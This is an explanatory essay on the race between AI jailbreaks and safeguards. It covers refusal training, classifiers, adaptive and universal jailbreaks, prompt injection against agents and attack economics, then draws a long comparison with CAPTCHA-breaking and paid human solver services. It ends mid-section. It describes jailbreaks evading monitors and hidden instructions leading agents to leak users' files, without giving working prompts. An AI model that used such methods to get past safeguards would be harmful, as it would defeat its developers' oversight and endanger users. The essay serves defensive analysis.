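# Will the Race Between AI Jailbreaks and Defenses Settle in the Defender's Favor?

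## What a jailbreak is, and what would count as the defender winning

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get help its developer meant to block. The model may be a chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, or an agent, which carries out tasks on its own with software tools. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network, and add further checks around them. Any such measure is called a safeguard. Jailbreaks are about as old as public chatbots. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that in ChatGPT's early days, adding a single block of text to almost any forbidden question was enough to get an answer.

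Safeguards have improved considerably since then, and so have the attacks. Models have also become more dangerous when jailbroken. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Whether defenders can end this contest, or keep it at a level they can tolerate, depends on how the safeguards work and on what counts as ending it.

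### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This doesn't teach it to refuse dangerous questions. Developers teach refusal later, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning, by showing the model prompts paired with the answers it should give. Some of these pairs match a dangerous prompt with a refusal. The training penalty for each answer is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to its successive tokens, so lowering the penalty makes the wanted answer more likely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that a training set with only about 5% refusals often yields safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. That figure applies to ordinary toxic prompts, not to ones designed to get around refusals.

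The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI long based the score on whether the model was right to comply or refuse, given the user's apparent intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show that small changes in wording can change how a model trained this way responds. They gave one such model, OpenAI's o3, two requests for the same technical figures on igniting a firework material from a distance. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, even though the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

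Part of the trouble is that a model learns whatever feature best separates the training examples, and that feature may be shallow. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces needless refusals to stock apologies in the training answers, which encourage models to rely on superficial cues. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the example of "inject", "drop" and "execute", which are alarming in a safety context but routine in database work. A model that relies on such cues will refuse some harmless requests and presumably also miss dangerous ones that avoid the cues.

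OpenAI's newer method, introduced with GPT-5, scores the answer instead of the request. Yuan and colleagues multiply two grades between 0 and 1, helpfulness h and safety s, to get the reward r = h × s. A thorough answer that plainly breaks the rules has s = 0, so its reward is zero. A bare refusal is safe but has a low h, so its reward is low. On a risky question, the highest-scoring answer is usually a general one that leaves out the operational detail. In a controlled comparison, the method made models safer on dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and about equally safe on openly malicious ones.

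Even so, refusal training alone remains a weak defense. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three small models. It tested whether the resulting refusal behavior avoided depending on a few fragile components, preserved general ability, and could be corrected with small edits. No method achieved all three.

### What stands around the model

Developers therefore add safety classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block dangerous ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a full set of safeguards for an imaginary developer. One classifier reads every request, and another reads the request together with the answer. The developer suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, then bans them, and in bad cases reports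 them to the police. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under a new name. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains its systems on newly found ones every 24 hours.

Real systems look much like this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations touching on biology or hacking and passes them to a slower model, which reasons about the content and blocks high-risk answers. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, another classifier monitors the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, and can pause the answer partway through. On a deliberately hard test set, the monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the hacking cases.

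Security engineers call this layering defense in depth. An attack must beat several independent safeguards to succeed. If refusal training and a filter each missed one dangerous request in ten, and their misses were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get through both. But misses are seldom unrelated, because a prompt that hides its purpose from the model may also hide it from the filter. OpenAI trains its layers separately for this reason.

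A useful jailbreak must also leave the model able to do the requested task. When OpenAI switched off blocking and ran its best machine-found jailbreak on a set of hacking tasks, the model solved 83.0% of them, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the same attack succeeded on 10% of tasks, and after further fixes it succeeded on none. An attack's "attack success rate" is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which it works.

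Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, although people often confuse the two terms, as the software developer Willison (2024) complained. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone else targets the user by hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The agent might then leak the user's private files or send messages in the user's name. Refusal training is of limited use here because sending an email is not a forbidden act. Some defenses instead limit what a deceived agent can do.

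### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Most jailbreaks unlock little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about a model the company released that June, calls a jailbreak narrow if it unblocks one specific behavior and universal if it unblocks a whole class of harmful ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes this testable by requiring a universal jailbreak to work on at least a given fraction of the harmful requests in a domain. CNAS uses "universal" more broadly, for techniques that may work across unrelated domains. The domain is the better unit because someone who wants to break into networks doesn't need a technique that also covers biology.

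The difference matters because serious misuse takes many steps. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works on the subject at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the effort would rise exponentially for an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each turn. If a narrow trick works nine times in ten, the chance that it works fifty times in a row is 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about half of one percent. But this holds only if a failed step ends the attempt, for instance through a ban. If the attacker can retry, the effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, which is a far smaller obstacle, so filters and account bans depend on each other.

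### Why the attacker moves second

A developer has to choose a model's safeguards before releasing it, and attackers can then study them for as long as they like. Researchers use the term "adaptive" for an attacker who knows the defense and designs the attack against it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that only an adaptive attacker gives a fair test. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that attackers know the defense. A defense that stops every prompt on a fixed list of old attacks may score well because the attacks are old.

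The defender also has the harder task, because it has to cover every possible wording, while the attacker needs only one that works. Davies's team does red-teaming, which means finding a system's weaknesses by attacking it with permission. By December 2025, the team had jailbroken every model it had tried over two years, developing more sophisticated attacks whenever the defenders made progress.

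Attackers gain less from moving second when the defender can respond. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see suspicious traffic, patch the weakness and ban the account, so an attacker's technique works only for a limited time. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, can't respond this way to attacks on copies that other people run.

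### Blocking more attacks blocks more harmless requests

A classifier in effect gives each request a score, and the developer decides how suspicious a score must be for the system to block the request. A stricter cutoff catches more attacks but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that get blocked. Because nearly all requests are harmless, even a small error rate can block many of them. In a hypothetical million requests, 100 of them dangerous, a filter that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 1% of the rest would block 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

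Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to make it harder for disguised attacks to obtain anything dangerous. It calls this band of blocked requests a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes company figures showing that more than 95% of sessions still ran without triggering a filter, but describes the filters as "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating for users.

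OpenAI's own biology tests show the opposite tradeoff. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse rose from 69.6% to 98.9%, but the share of safe responses fell from 95.5% to 91.1% on dual-use requests and from 96.1% to 94.3% on severe ones. These figures are for the models without the filters around them.

Better engineering can make a system more resistant to jailbreaks without making it refuse many more harmless requests, and sometimes it can reduce those refusals too. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early filter withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming but refused far too much, and that an updated version was about as robust on synthetic tests while raising refusal rates by only 0.38%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests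 more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Developers can also be stricter with some users than others. OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. A low attack success rate means little unless we also know how many harmless requests the system blocked, because a model that refused everything would be perfectly secure.

### Four meanings of "settled"

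People who expect the race to settle in the defender's favor can have quite different outcomes in mind:

- *Elimination*: no jailbreak exists.
- *Price*: finding a jailbreak costs more than it is worth to nearly all attackers, and this lasts.
- *Containment*: jailbreaks happen but do little harm.
- *Replacement*: safety stops depending on the model's refusal.

Almost no one who builds these systems promises to eliminate jailbreaks. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. CNAS explains that a model approximates the line between allowed and forbidden from a limited set of examples, and no such approximation is perfect. Testing couldn't prove that a model has no jailbreaks either, because testers who find none may have missed some.

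Defenders more often aim to make jailbreaks harder to find. OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model and aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. The natural measure is the cost to jailbreak, the money or expert time needed to find one working universal jailbreak. This cost can rise quickly. Davies's team needed about ten minutes for one model and over seven hours for another that came out six months later. Keeping the cost high is harder, and a high cost on release day helps little if new methods halve it every few months. The defender needs a plateau, a lasting state in which new attacks no longer push the cost back down.

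Containment concerns the consequences of a jailbreak. A technique that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer does little damage however easily it works, and it would score zero on a draft severity scale from Anthropic. Under replacement, the developer might reserve the dangerous capability for vetted users, so that a jailbreak of the public system unlocks less. Some legitimate users would then lose access or have to prove who they are. These outcomes can coexist, and containment could hold even in a year when jailbreaks become much easier to obtain.

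### When an attack pays

The idea of price can be made exact. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of a criminal who wants money. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and building the attack. Carried over to jailbreaks, an attack pays when

N(v − c) > F

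F is the cost of finding the jailbreak, N is the number of uses before the developer patches it or bans the account, v is the value of each use to the attacker, and c is the cost of each use. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | N | v | c | F | N(v − c) | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast patching | 100 | $150 | $30 | $20,000 | $12,000 | No |
| Slow patching | 400 | $150 | $30 | $20,000 | $48,000 | Yes |
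| Slow patching, strict identity checks | 400 | $150 | $110 | $20,000 | $16,000 | No |
| Fast patching, cheap automated search | 100 | $150 | $30 | $5,000 | $12,000 | Yes |

With the values in the top row, the attacker breaks even after F/(v − c) uses, or about 167. The defender can win by patching sooner or making each use more expensive, even if the jailbreak is no harder to find. Better tools can cut the cost of the search enough that the defender loses despite making no mistakes.

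Once someone posts a working jailbreak, F falls to almost nothing for everyone else, and the defender's only remaining protections are quick patching and the cost of each use. This is one reason the hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever their price drops below what a novice attacker might pay.

### Where price protects least

Carlini and colleagues model attackers who want money, and note that others act from curiosity or ideology, or for a state. For someone who wants to kill a large number of people, v has no market price and may exceed any F they can afford. One use may also be enough, in which case N = 1, the condition becomes v − c > F, and a patch after the first success comes too late.

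The rule is also based on the attacker's gains, which may be tiny next to everyone else's losses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a high price deters 999 of every 1,000 would-be attackers. If the crime is a fraud, the remaining attacker does $50,000 of damage. If the crime is releasing a pathogen, with a 1% chance of success and $10 billion of damage if it succeeds, the remaining attacker does an expected $100 million of damage, 2,000 times as much.

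Clymer and colleagues therefore judge safeguards by the expected harm that remains. They estimate how much time novices would spend on an attempt, how much longer the safeguards would make the work take, and how many attempts would still succeed. They require the total expected harm to stay below a fixed threshold. Their novice has up to $30,000, more than the $20,000 cost of the search in the table.

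This worry has a partial answer. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help, so a single answer slipping through matters less and each further question is another chance to catch the person. The "one success" the attacker needs is then a whole project. This helps the defender a great deal against narrow jailbreaks, but much less against a universal one that escapes the monitors, because the attacker finds it once and can use it at every step.

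## Distorted-text CAPTCHAs and the programs that learned to read them

A CAPTCHA is an automated test that most people can pass and current programs can't. Websites use CAPTCHAs to keep out bots, which are programs that open email accounts, post spam or buy up tickets. For years the usual test was to type in a line of distorted letters. A stricter test turned away more bots but also more people, and a company that filters requests to an AI model faces the same difficulty. The defenders clearly lost the contest over distorted text, because programs learned to read it.

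### A test built on an unsolved problem

The idea dates from 1996, when Naor proposed in *Verification of a human in the loop* that a website make each user solve a small problem before it processes a request. People should find the problem easy, but the best known programs should fail on a fair share of examples. The next year, engineers at the computer maker DEC built the first working version to stop programs from flooding the AltaVista search engine with web addresses. It used slightly distorted characters and worked well, although its designers meant it to defeat only off-the-shelf text-reading software.

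A group at Carnegie Mellon University and IBM coined the word CAPTCHA in 2000. The 2003 paper *CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, illustrates the need for CAPTCHAs with an online poll on the best graduate school for computer science. Carnegie Mellon students wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and MIT students responded with their own program. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000.

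The paper defines a test as an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with probability greater than β, and if any program that passes with probability greater than η could be used to solve a hard AI problem. "Hard" means that no current program solves the problem and that AI researchers agree it is difficult. The test's code must also be public, with only its random choices hidden, so the definition assumes an adaptive attacker.

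This led to an appealing argument that the test is useful whether or not anyone breaks it. Websites can use it to tell people from programs as long as nobody breaks it, and anyone who does has solved a useful problem in AI.

Von Ahn and colleagues conceded that many AI researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually. They noted that a cryptographer who fears that attackers can factor 1,024-bit numbers can switch to 2,048-bit ones, but an AI problem has no such setting. They suggested repeating the test instead. If the best program passes 10% of the time, requiring it to pass twice in a row cuts its success rate to 1%. They also pointed out that a CAPTCHA has to resist attack only while someone is answering it, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years.

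### Why one success in a hundred is enough

A bot faces almost no penalty for a wrong answer, so it can keep trying. Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) warned in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* that a test might be too weak even if people passed it 90% of the time and programs only 1%. Their group at Microsoft, which called CAPTCHAs "HIPs", wanted programs to succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries.

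That target comes from comparing a program with a person hired to type the answers. Let a be the cost of one automated try, h the cost of one correct answer from a hired person, and p the program's success rate. The program needs 1/p tries on average, so each correct answer costs a/p. The program is cheaper when

a/p < h, or equivalently p > a/h

If an automated attempt at a CAPTCHA costs one ten-thousandth of what a person charges to solve one, a program with a 0.01% success rate matches the human price per correct answer. At a 1% success rate, each correct answer costs a hundredth of that price.

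Speed matters too. If each try takes a tenth of a second, one computer can make 864,000 tries a day, which yields 8,640 accounts at a 1% success rate and 86 at 0.01%. If the website blocks each internet address after ten tries, a 1% solver will get an account from only about 9.6% of addresses (1 − 0.99¹⁰). But an attacker who controls 10,000 hijacked computers would still get about 960 accounts.

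Attackers can also skip puzzles that are hard for their program. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, therefore distinguish coverage, the share of puzzles a program attempts, from precision, the share of its answers that are right. They consider a CAPTCHA broken once precision reaches 1%, and they call Microsoft's 0.01% threshold too ambitious because random guessing can sometimes reach it.

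Even an unbroken CAPTCHA was only a modest obstacle to spam. Chellapilla and colleagues estimated that a sign-up puzzle cost spammers at most 0.002 cents per message sent. The lowest estimates of what a message cost or earned a spammer were around 0.0025 cents, and for many spammers the figure was five to ten times that. By the break-even rule for attacks, spam could still be profitable.

### Reading letters proves easy

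Yahoo protected its free email accounts with a CAPTCHA called EZ-Gimpy, which showed one distorted English word on a cluttered background. In 2003 Mori and Malik, two computer vision researchers at Berkeley, broke it by matching shapes, as they described in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*. Their method describes a point on an outline by how the rest of the outline is arranged around it, then looks for similar descriptions among stored shapes. A version that found letters and then assembled them into words solved 158 of 191 puzzles. A version that looked for whole words solved 176, or 92%.

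They also attacked a harder test, Gimpy, which printed pairs of overlapping words and asked the user to name any three words. Even people often couldn't read its individual letters, so only the whole-word method was practical. That method solved 33% of the puzzles, but it was tried on only 24. EZ-Gimpy was also vulnerable to guessing because its dictionary had only 561 words. A blind guess would be right about 0.18% of the time, 18 times Microsoft's target.

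In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla and Simard of Microsoft attacked six CAPTCHAs then in use. They split the job into segmentation, which finds where each letter is, and recognition, which identifies the letter. They wrote a short custom routine for segmentation and trained a neural network for recognition. If the routine separates all the letters in a share s of puzzles, and the network reads each letter correctly with probability r, the program solves a puzzle of n letters with probability s × rⁿ.

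| CAPTCHA | Letters separated (s) | Each letter read (r) | Average length (n) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, from August 2004 | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, original | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

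The network read individual letters well in every CAPTCHA, so a CAPTCHA's strength depended mostly on how hard its letters were to separate. Yahoo's 2004 redesign dropped dictionary words and added lines and arcs, but this kind of attack, which did not use a dictionary, solved the new puzzles more often than the old ones.

The Microsoft group then tested people and the network on the same single characters. For *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005), the group recruited 44 employees of a large software company and ran seven experiments, each with a different kind of distortion or clutter at increasing strength. The network matched or beat the people in all seven, and the gap was widest where the distortion was strong. When small ripples bent the strokes of a letter, people did poorly from level 60 upward, while the network still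 read more than 99.5% of characters at level 60 and more than 96% at level 80. Designers could no longer expect much protection from making individual letters hard to read.

### Hiding where the letters are

That left the difficulty of segmentation as the defense. Microsoft's new design scattered extra arcs among the letters so that a program would mistake some of them for characters. If a program finds 20 candidate characters and only eight are real, there are 125,970 ways to choose eight.

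In a study of 38 employees by Chellapilla and colleagues, participants read more than 91% of the characters correctly, but a user had to get all eight right to pass. If errors were independent, 91% accuracy per character would mean solving only 47% of puzzles (0.91⁸). The true figure was probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the worst images, but there was already little room to make the puzzle harder.

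The design lasted a few years. In *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* (2008), Yan and El Ahmad described a program that correctly separated the letters in 92% of 500 new puzzles, taking about 80 milliseconds per puzzle on an ordinary desktop computer. They developed it from 100 samples, without machine learning. The false strokes differed from real letters in size, shape and position, and every puzzle contained exactly eight characters, which made it easier to work out where letters had run together. Yan and El Ahmad didn't run the recognition step, but assuming a network could read 95% of single letters, they estimated an overall success rate of 0.92 × 0.95⁸, or about 61%, compared with Microsoft's target of 0.01%.

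They thought the most promising remaining defense was to crowd letters together until they touched, as Google was beginning to do. Yahoo adopted the idea in March 2008. Yan and El Ahmad estimated that their methods would still solve 8.7% of Google's puzzles and 25.9% of Yahoo's new ones, though Google soon appeared to have fixed the weakness they had used. Crowding also confused people, because "cl" can look like "d" and "rn" like "m". About 6% of Google's puzzles and 10% of Yahoo's contained such ambiguities.

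### From one attack per design to one attack for all

Until 2011, an attacker generally needed a new routine for each CAPTCHA, and a designer could get ahead again for a while by changing the puzzle. This advantage shrank that year, when Bursztein and colleagues at Stanford tested a single tool, Decaptcha, on 15 CAPTCHAs from popular websites. It solved 13 of them at least 1% of the time, enough to count as broken, and five at least half the time. NBC News reported success rates of 43% for eBay and 25% for Wikipedia. Seven of the 15 required no new algorithm. Decaptcha did not break the CAPTCHAs from Google and reCAPTCHA, a service that supplied CAPTCHAs to other sites, both of which crowded their letters together.

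Programs soon learned to read distorted-text CAPTCHAs. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) describes a neural network that Google researchers built to read house numbers in street photographs. The network read the whole number directly from the image, without a separate step to find the digits. The same approach was 99.8% accurate on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text.

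Also in 2014, *The End is Nigh*, by Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, presented a solver that needed no adjustment from one design to the next. It considered many possible ways to cut an image into letters, scored how closely each piece resembled a known character, and used the scores to decide both where the letters were and what they were. During training, people corrected some of its mistakes. The solver passed the 1% mark on all eight designs tested, with success rates from 5.33% on Yahoo's to 55.22% on a new version of Baidu's. For reCAPTCHA, the paper gives a figure of about 22% in one place and 33% in another, both far more than an attacker needs.

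Attackers had gone from narrow techniques to something close to the equivalent of a universal jailbreak. Designers could no longer rely on a new font or a new kind of clutter to make attackers start over. Bursztein and colleagues now warn readers of their 2011 paper that general solvers have made its design advice obsolete. Websites turned to image puzzles and to scoring how suspicious each visitor looked.

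### Why the designers ran out of room

In 2005, Chellapilla and colleagues described a "sweet spot" of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for programs. They correctly predicted that it would shrink, because programs would improve and people would not. Distorting single letters stopped being useful first, since it reduced people's accuracy more than a trained network's. Crowding letters together worked better and remained useful for several more years, but it made some puzzles ambiguous for everyone.

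By 2011 the strongest puzzles may also have been the hardest for people. In earlier measurements cited by Bursztein and colleagues, people were 72% to 75% accurate on reCAPTCHA and 89% to 98% accurate on four of the CAPTCHAs that Decaptcha broke. The real gap may be smaller, because the earlier researchers didn't know the true answers to the real puzzles and had to estimate accuracy. On the Stanford group's imitations of reCAPTCHA, people scored 93%.

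Later redesigns gave very little additional protection. Between 2011 and 2013, reCAPTCHA distorted its text more heavily, and the general solver's success rate in Bursztein and colleagues' tests went from 22.67% to 22.34%. When Baidu switched to hollow letters, the solver's success rate on its CAPTCHAs rose from 38.68% to 55.22%.

Requiring several puzzles in a row, which was supposed to work like a longer key in cryptography, fails for the same reason. Suppose people pass a puzzle 90% of the time. If a program passes 10% of the time, requiring two puzzles reduces its chances to 1%, and 81% of people still get through. If the program passes 60% of the time, as Yan and El Ahmad estimated for Microsoft's design, it takes nine puzzles to reduce its chances to about 1%, and only 39% of people would pass them all. A website could allow a few mistakes, but von Ahn and colleagues show that the number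 of puzzles needed then generally grows with the inverse square of the gap between people's and programs' pass rates. Halving the gap means about four times as many puzzles, and no number is enough once programs pass as often as people.

*A blessing in disguise* (2019) reports that some carefully chosen changes to an image confuse programs badly but hardly bother people, and suggests using them to make CAPTCHAs hard for programs again. These CAPTCHAs would stop working if attackers trained programs to tolerate the changes.

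The defender of an AI model has one advantage over a CAPTCHA designer. CAPTCHAs had to stay readable to people, whose eyesight stayed the same while the attackers' software improved. A safety classifier is itself an AI system, so progress in AI can strengthen the defense as well as the attack.

### Did someone win either way?

The argument that a broken CAPTCHA means progress in AI was partly right. Mori and Malik worked on EZ-Gimpy because it was a good test of recognizing objects in clutter, and they presented their methods as part of a general approach to that problem. Von Ahn and colleagues welcomed the result as the kind of progress they had hoped for.

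But the argument holds only if every successful attack solves the underlying problem, and many did not. Yan and El Ahmad beat Microsoft's puzzle by exploiting its fixed length and its recognizable false strokes, which did little to help computers separate letters in general. The 2003 paper required a proof that breaking the test would solve a hard problem, but it acknowledged that Yahoo's CAPTCHA had none. Attackers also needed far less accuracy than a solution to the underlying problem would require. A program that reads only one puzzle in twenty can still open thousands of email accounts, so a test could fail as security long before anyone had solved the problem it was built on.

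The most impressive result also came about in the opposite way from what the argument describes. Goodfellow and colleagues developed their network to read house numbers, and its ability to read CAPTCHAs followed from that. Progress in AI would probably have ended the distorted-text test even if no one had set out to break it. Where the science did benefit, the websites that had relied on the test still needed another way to keep bots out.

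## Paid human CAPTCHA solvers, and what replaced the puzzle

Attackers could pay people to read distorted text before software was able to read it. When a website shows a bot a puzzle, the bot forwards the image to a hired worker and gets the answer back within seconds. Better puzzles don't stop this, because any CAPTCHA has to let people through. Websites have since moved from puzzles to judging a visitor's browsing history, device or credentials. They also have to decide how to treat AI agents that browse for real customers.

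### Answers by the thousand

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied this trade from both sides. The group, at the University of California, San Diego, bought from eight solving services and signed up as workers at two. As customers, the researchers sent each service one CAPTCHA every five minutes for up to 133 days, using puzzles from reCAPTCHA and 25 popular websites. They also sent bursts of requests to find out how many puzzles a service could handle at once. Two of the eight services closed during the study. These are the results for the other six:

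| Service | Price per 1,000 | Correct answers | Median wait | Puzzles solved per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigate | $1.00 | 87.6% | 9.6 s | 27–41 |
| CaptchaBot | $1.00 | 86.7% | 12.8 s | 14–15 |
| DeCaptcher | $2.00 | 89.7% | 17.1 s | 14–15 |
| BeatCaptchas | $6.00 | 89.7% | 17.3 s | 8 |
| BypassCaptcha | $6.50 | 80.1% | 14.1 s | 4 |
| ImageToText | $20.00 | 88.7% | 9.4 s | no figure |

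Higher-priced services often offered nothing extra. BeatCaptchas charged three times as much as DeCaptcher, but some of its error messages were identical to DeCaptcher's, so it was probably reselling the same workers' answers. Antigate, one of the two cheapest services, never reached its capacity in the tests. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that it had at least 400 to 500 workers available at the time, and that the industry could solve on the order of a million CAPTCHAs a day.

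Joining as workers raised an ethical problem, because the answers would help someone get around a website's defenses. Instead of solving the puzzles themselves, the researchers sent each one back to the same service as paying customers, and its regular workers solved it. The two job sites paid $0.50 to $1 per thousand answers. Advertisements had offered as much as $10 in 2007, but employers then shifted their hiring from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam, and by 2010 a rate of $0.75 was common. At 12 seconds per puzzle, that comes to less than 25 cents an hour. The 100 best-paid workers at one site averaged $106.31 a month at the start of December 2009. One month later, after the site cut its bonuses, the average was $47.32.

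Software could barely compete with such wages. At $0.50 per thousand, $10,000 buys 20 million answers from people. A program that costs the same to write and solves 30% of one website's puzzles would need about 67 million attempts to match that. A careful website would notice the unusual failure rate and change its puzzle long before then. The owner of one solving service, interviewed anonymously, had tried software and called it "a big waste of time." Motoyama and colleagues concluded that careful websites had largely won the contest against programs. That was a reasonable view in 2010, a few years before general solvers made it unnecessary to write a new program for each puzzle design.

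### The ceiling on a puzzle's security

The price of getting past a puzzle is the lower of the two costs compared earlier, a/p for a program (the cost of one try divided by its success rate) and h for a hired person:

cost per pass = min(a/p, h)

Making the puzzle harder for machines raises only a/p, the expected cost of a machine solution. Once that exceeds h, the price of a human solution, attackers can pay people instead, so further difficulty adds no security. In 2010, h was about a tenth of a cent.

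A website could try to raise h with longer puzzles, but its real users would have to solve them too. A puzzle that takes 12 seconds costs the attacker a tenth of a cent. It costs a user who values their time at $15 an hour about five cents, or fifty times as much. Doubling the puzzle's length would cost the attacker another tenth of a cent and each user another five cents.

New kinds of puzzle held off paid solvers only briefly. In December 2009 Microsoft started using Asirra, which asked people to pick out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs, on one of its websites. Less than six weeks later, DeCaptcher added Asirra to its price list at $4 per thousand instead of $2. In tests by Motoyama and colleagues, DeCaptcher's workers got 46.5% of these puzzles right, with a median time of 39 seconds. Customers paid only for correct answers, so each pass cost them a fifth of a cent more with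 Asirra.

Workers often failed puzzles that tested knowledge instead of eyesight. When the researchers wrote digits as English words and asked for the numerals, accuracy fell to between 38% and 62% at five services and below 5% at the sixth. Antigate itself used such a test to keep out Western visitors, requiring them to type the name of Russia's prime minister in Cyrillic. But a test that excludes hired workers in Bangladesh also excludes ordinary users there, and Motoyama and colleagues knew of no general version that avoided this.

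### Working out a spammer's profit

Even so, the San Diego group thought CAPTCHAs were worth having, because a small cost can ruin a business with tiny margins. Spammers solve CAPTCHAs to open email accounts. If an account sends N messages before the provider closes it, each message earns v, and the CAPTCHA costs F, the profit per account is

profit = Nv − F

This is the earlier rule for when an attack pays, with the cost of each further use set to zero. Motoyama and colleagues take v to be about $0.00001, from a study of spam that advertised medicines. With F at $0.001, the spammer breaks even after 100 messages. For a million accounts, the sums are:

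| Messages per account | Revenue | Cost of CAPTCHAs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $500 | $1,000 | −$500 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |

The researchers warn that v comes from a single study and could be far from the true value, but their argument holds for other values. The CAPTCHA only has to keep accounts unprofitable until a second, more expensive defense takes over, such as a text message to the user's phone or closure of the account. The best time to switch is the spammer's break-even point, since checking earlier bothers legitimate users for no benefit.

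Google was already doing something similar, asking for confirmation by text message only when someone had passed a CAPTCHA and then looked suspicious, for example by opening several accounts from one internet address. The researchers had informal evidence that Gmail accounts, which had typically sold for $8 per thousand on the underground market, then became hard to buy at any price. The phone number requirement was probably the main reason, because a worker can type thousands of CAPTCHA answers a day but has few phone numbers.

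The journalist Brian Krebs wrote in Krebs on Security (2012) that CAPTCHAs would be ineffective at preventing automated sign-ups as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. This is true for any account worth much more than a tenth of a cent. A CAPTCHA can still protect an obscure blog, where a spam comment earns less than that.

### What a pass costs in 2026

AI now does most of the solving, but retail prices have not collapsed. The solving service 2Captcha charges $0.50 to $1.00 per thousand ordinary image puzzles and $1.00 to $2.99 per thousand for reCAPTCHA v2, Google's checkbox-and-pictures design, according to *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026). Capterra's *2Captcha Software Pricing, Alternatives & More 2026* reports that the service's AI models handle most tasks and pass low-confidence ones to human workers. xpay's *CapSolver Pricing* (2026) lists $0.80 for reCAPTCHA v2 at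 a rival service. The lowest figure, $0.20 at a service that uses only AI, comes from ipcost's *The 10 best CAPTCHA solvers in 2026*, a comparison page.

The range is close to what Antigate and DeCaptcher charged in 2010. At its lowest price, if each message still earns the same, the spammer breaks even after 20 messages instead of 100. The accounts that lost $500 after 50 messages each would now make $300. The email provider would have to introduce its second check after a fifth as many messages, so more legitimate users would run into it.

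Attackers with some technical skill don't need to pay anyone. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, solved reCAPTCHA's pictures with free models on an ordinary laptop, using an estimated 10 to 15 joules per puzzle. At that rate, one kilowatt-hour of electricity would cover at least 240,000 puzzles. Solving the same kinds of puzzle with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, a powerful general model, cost them an average of 15 cents for the easier kind and 27 cents for the harder one, at least 50 times what 2Captcha charges.

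### A checkbox, then pictures

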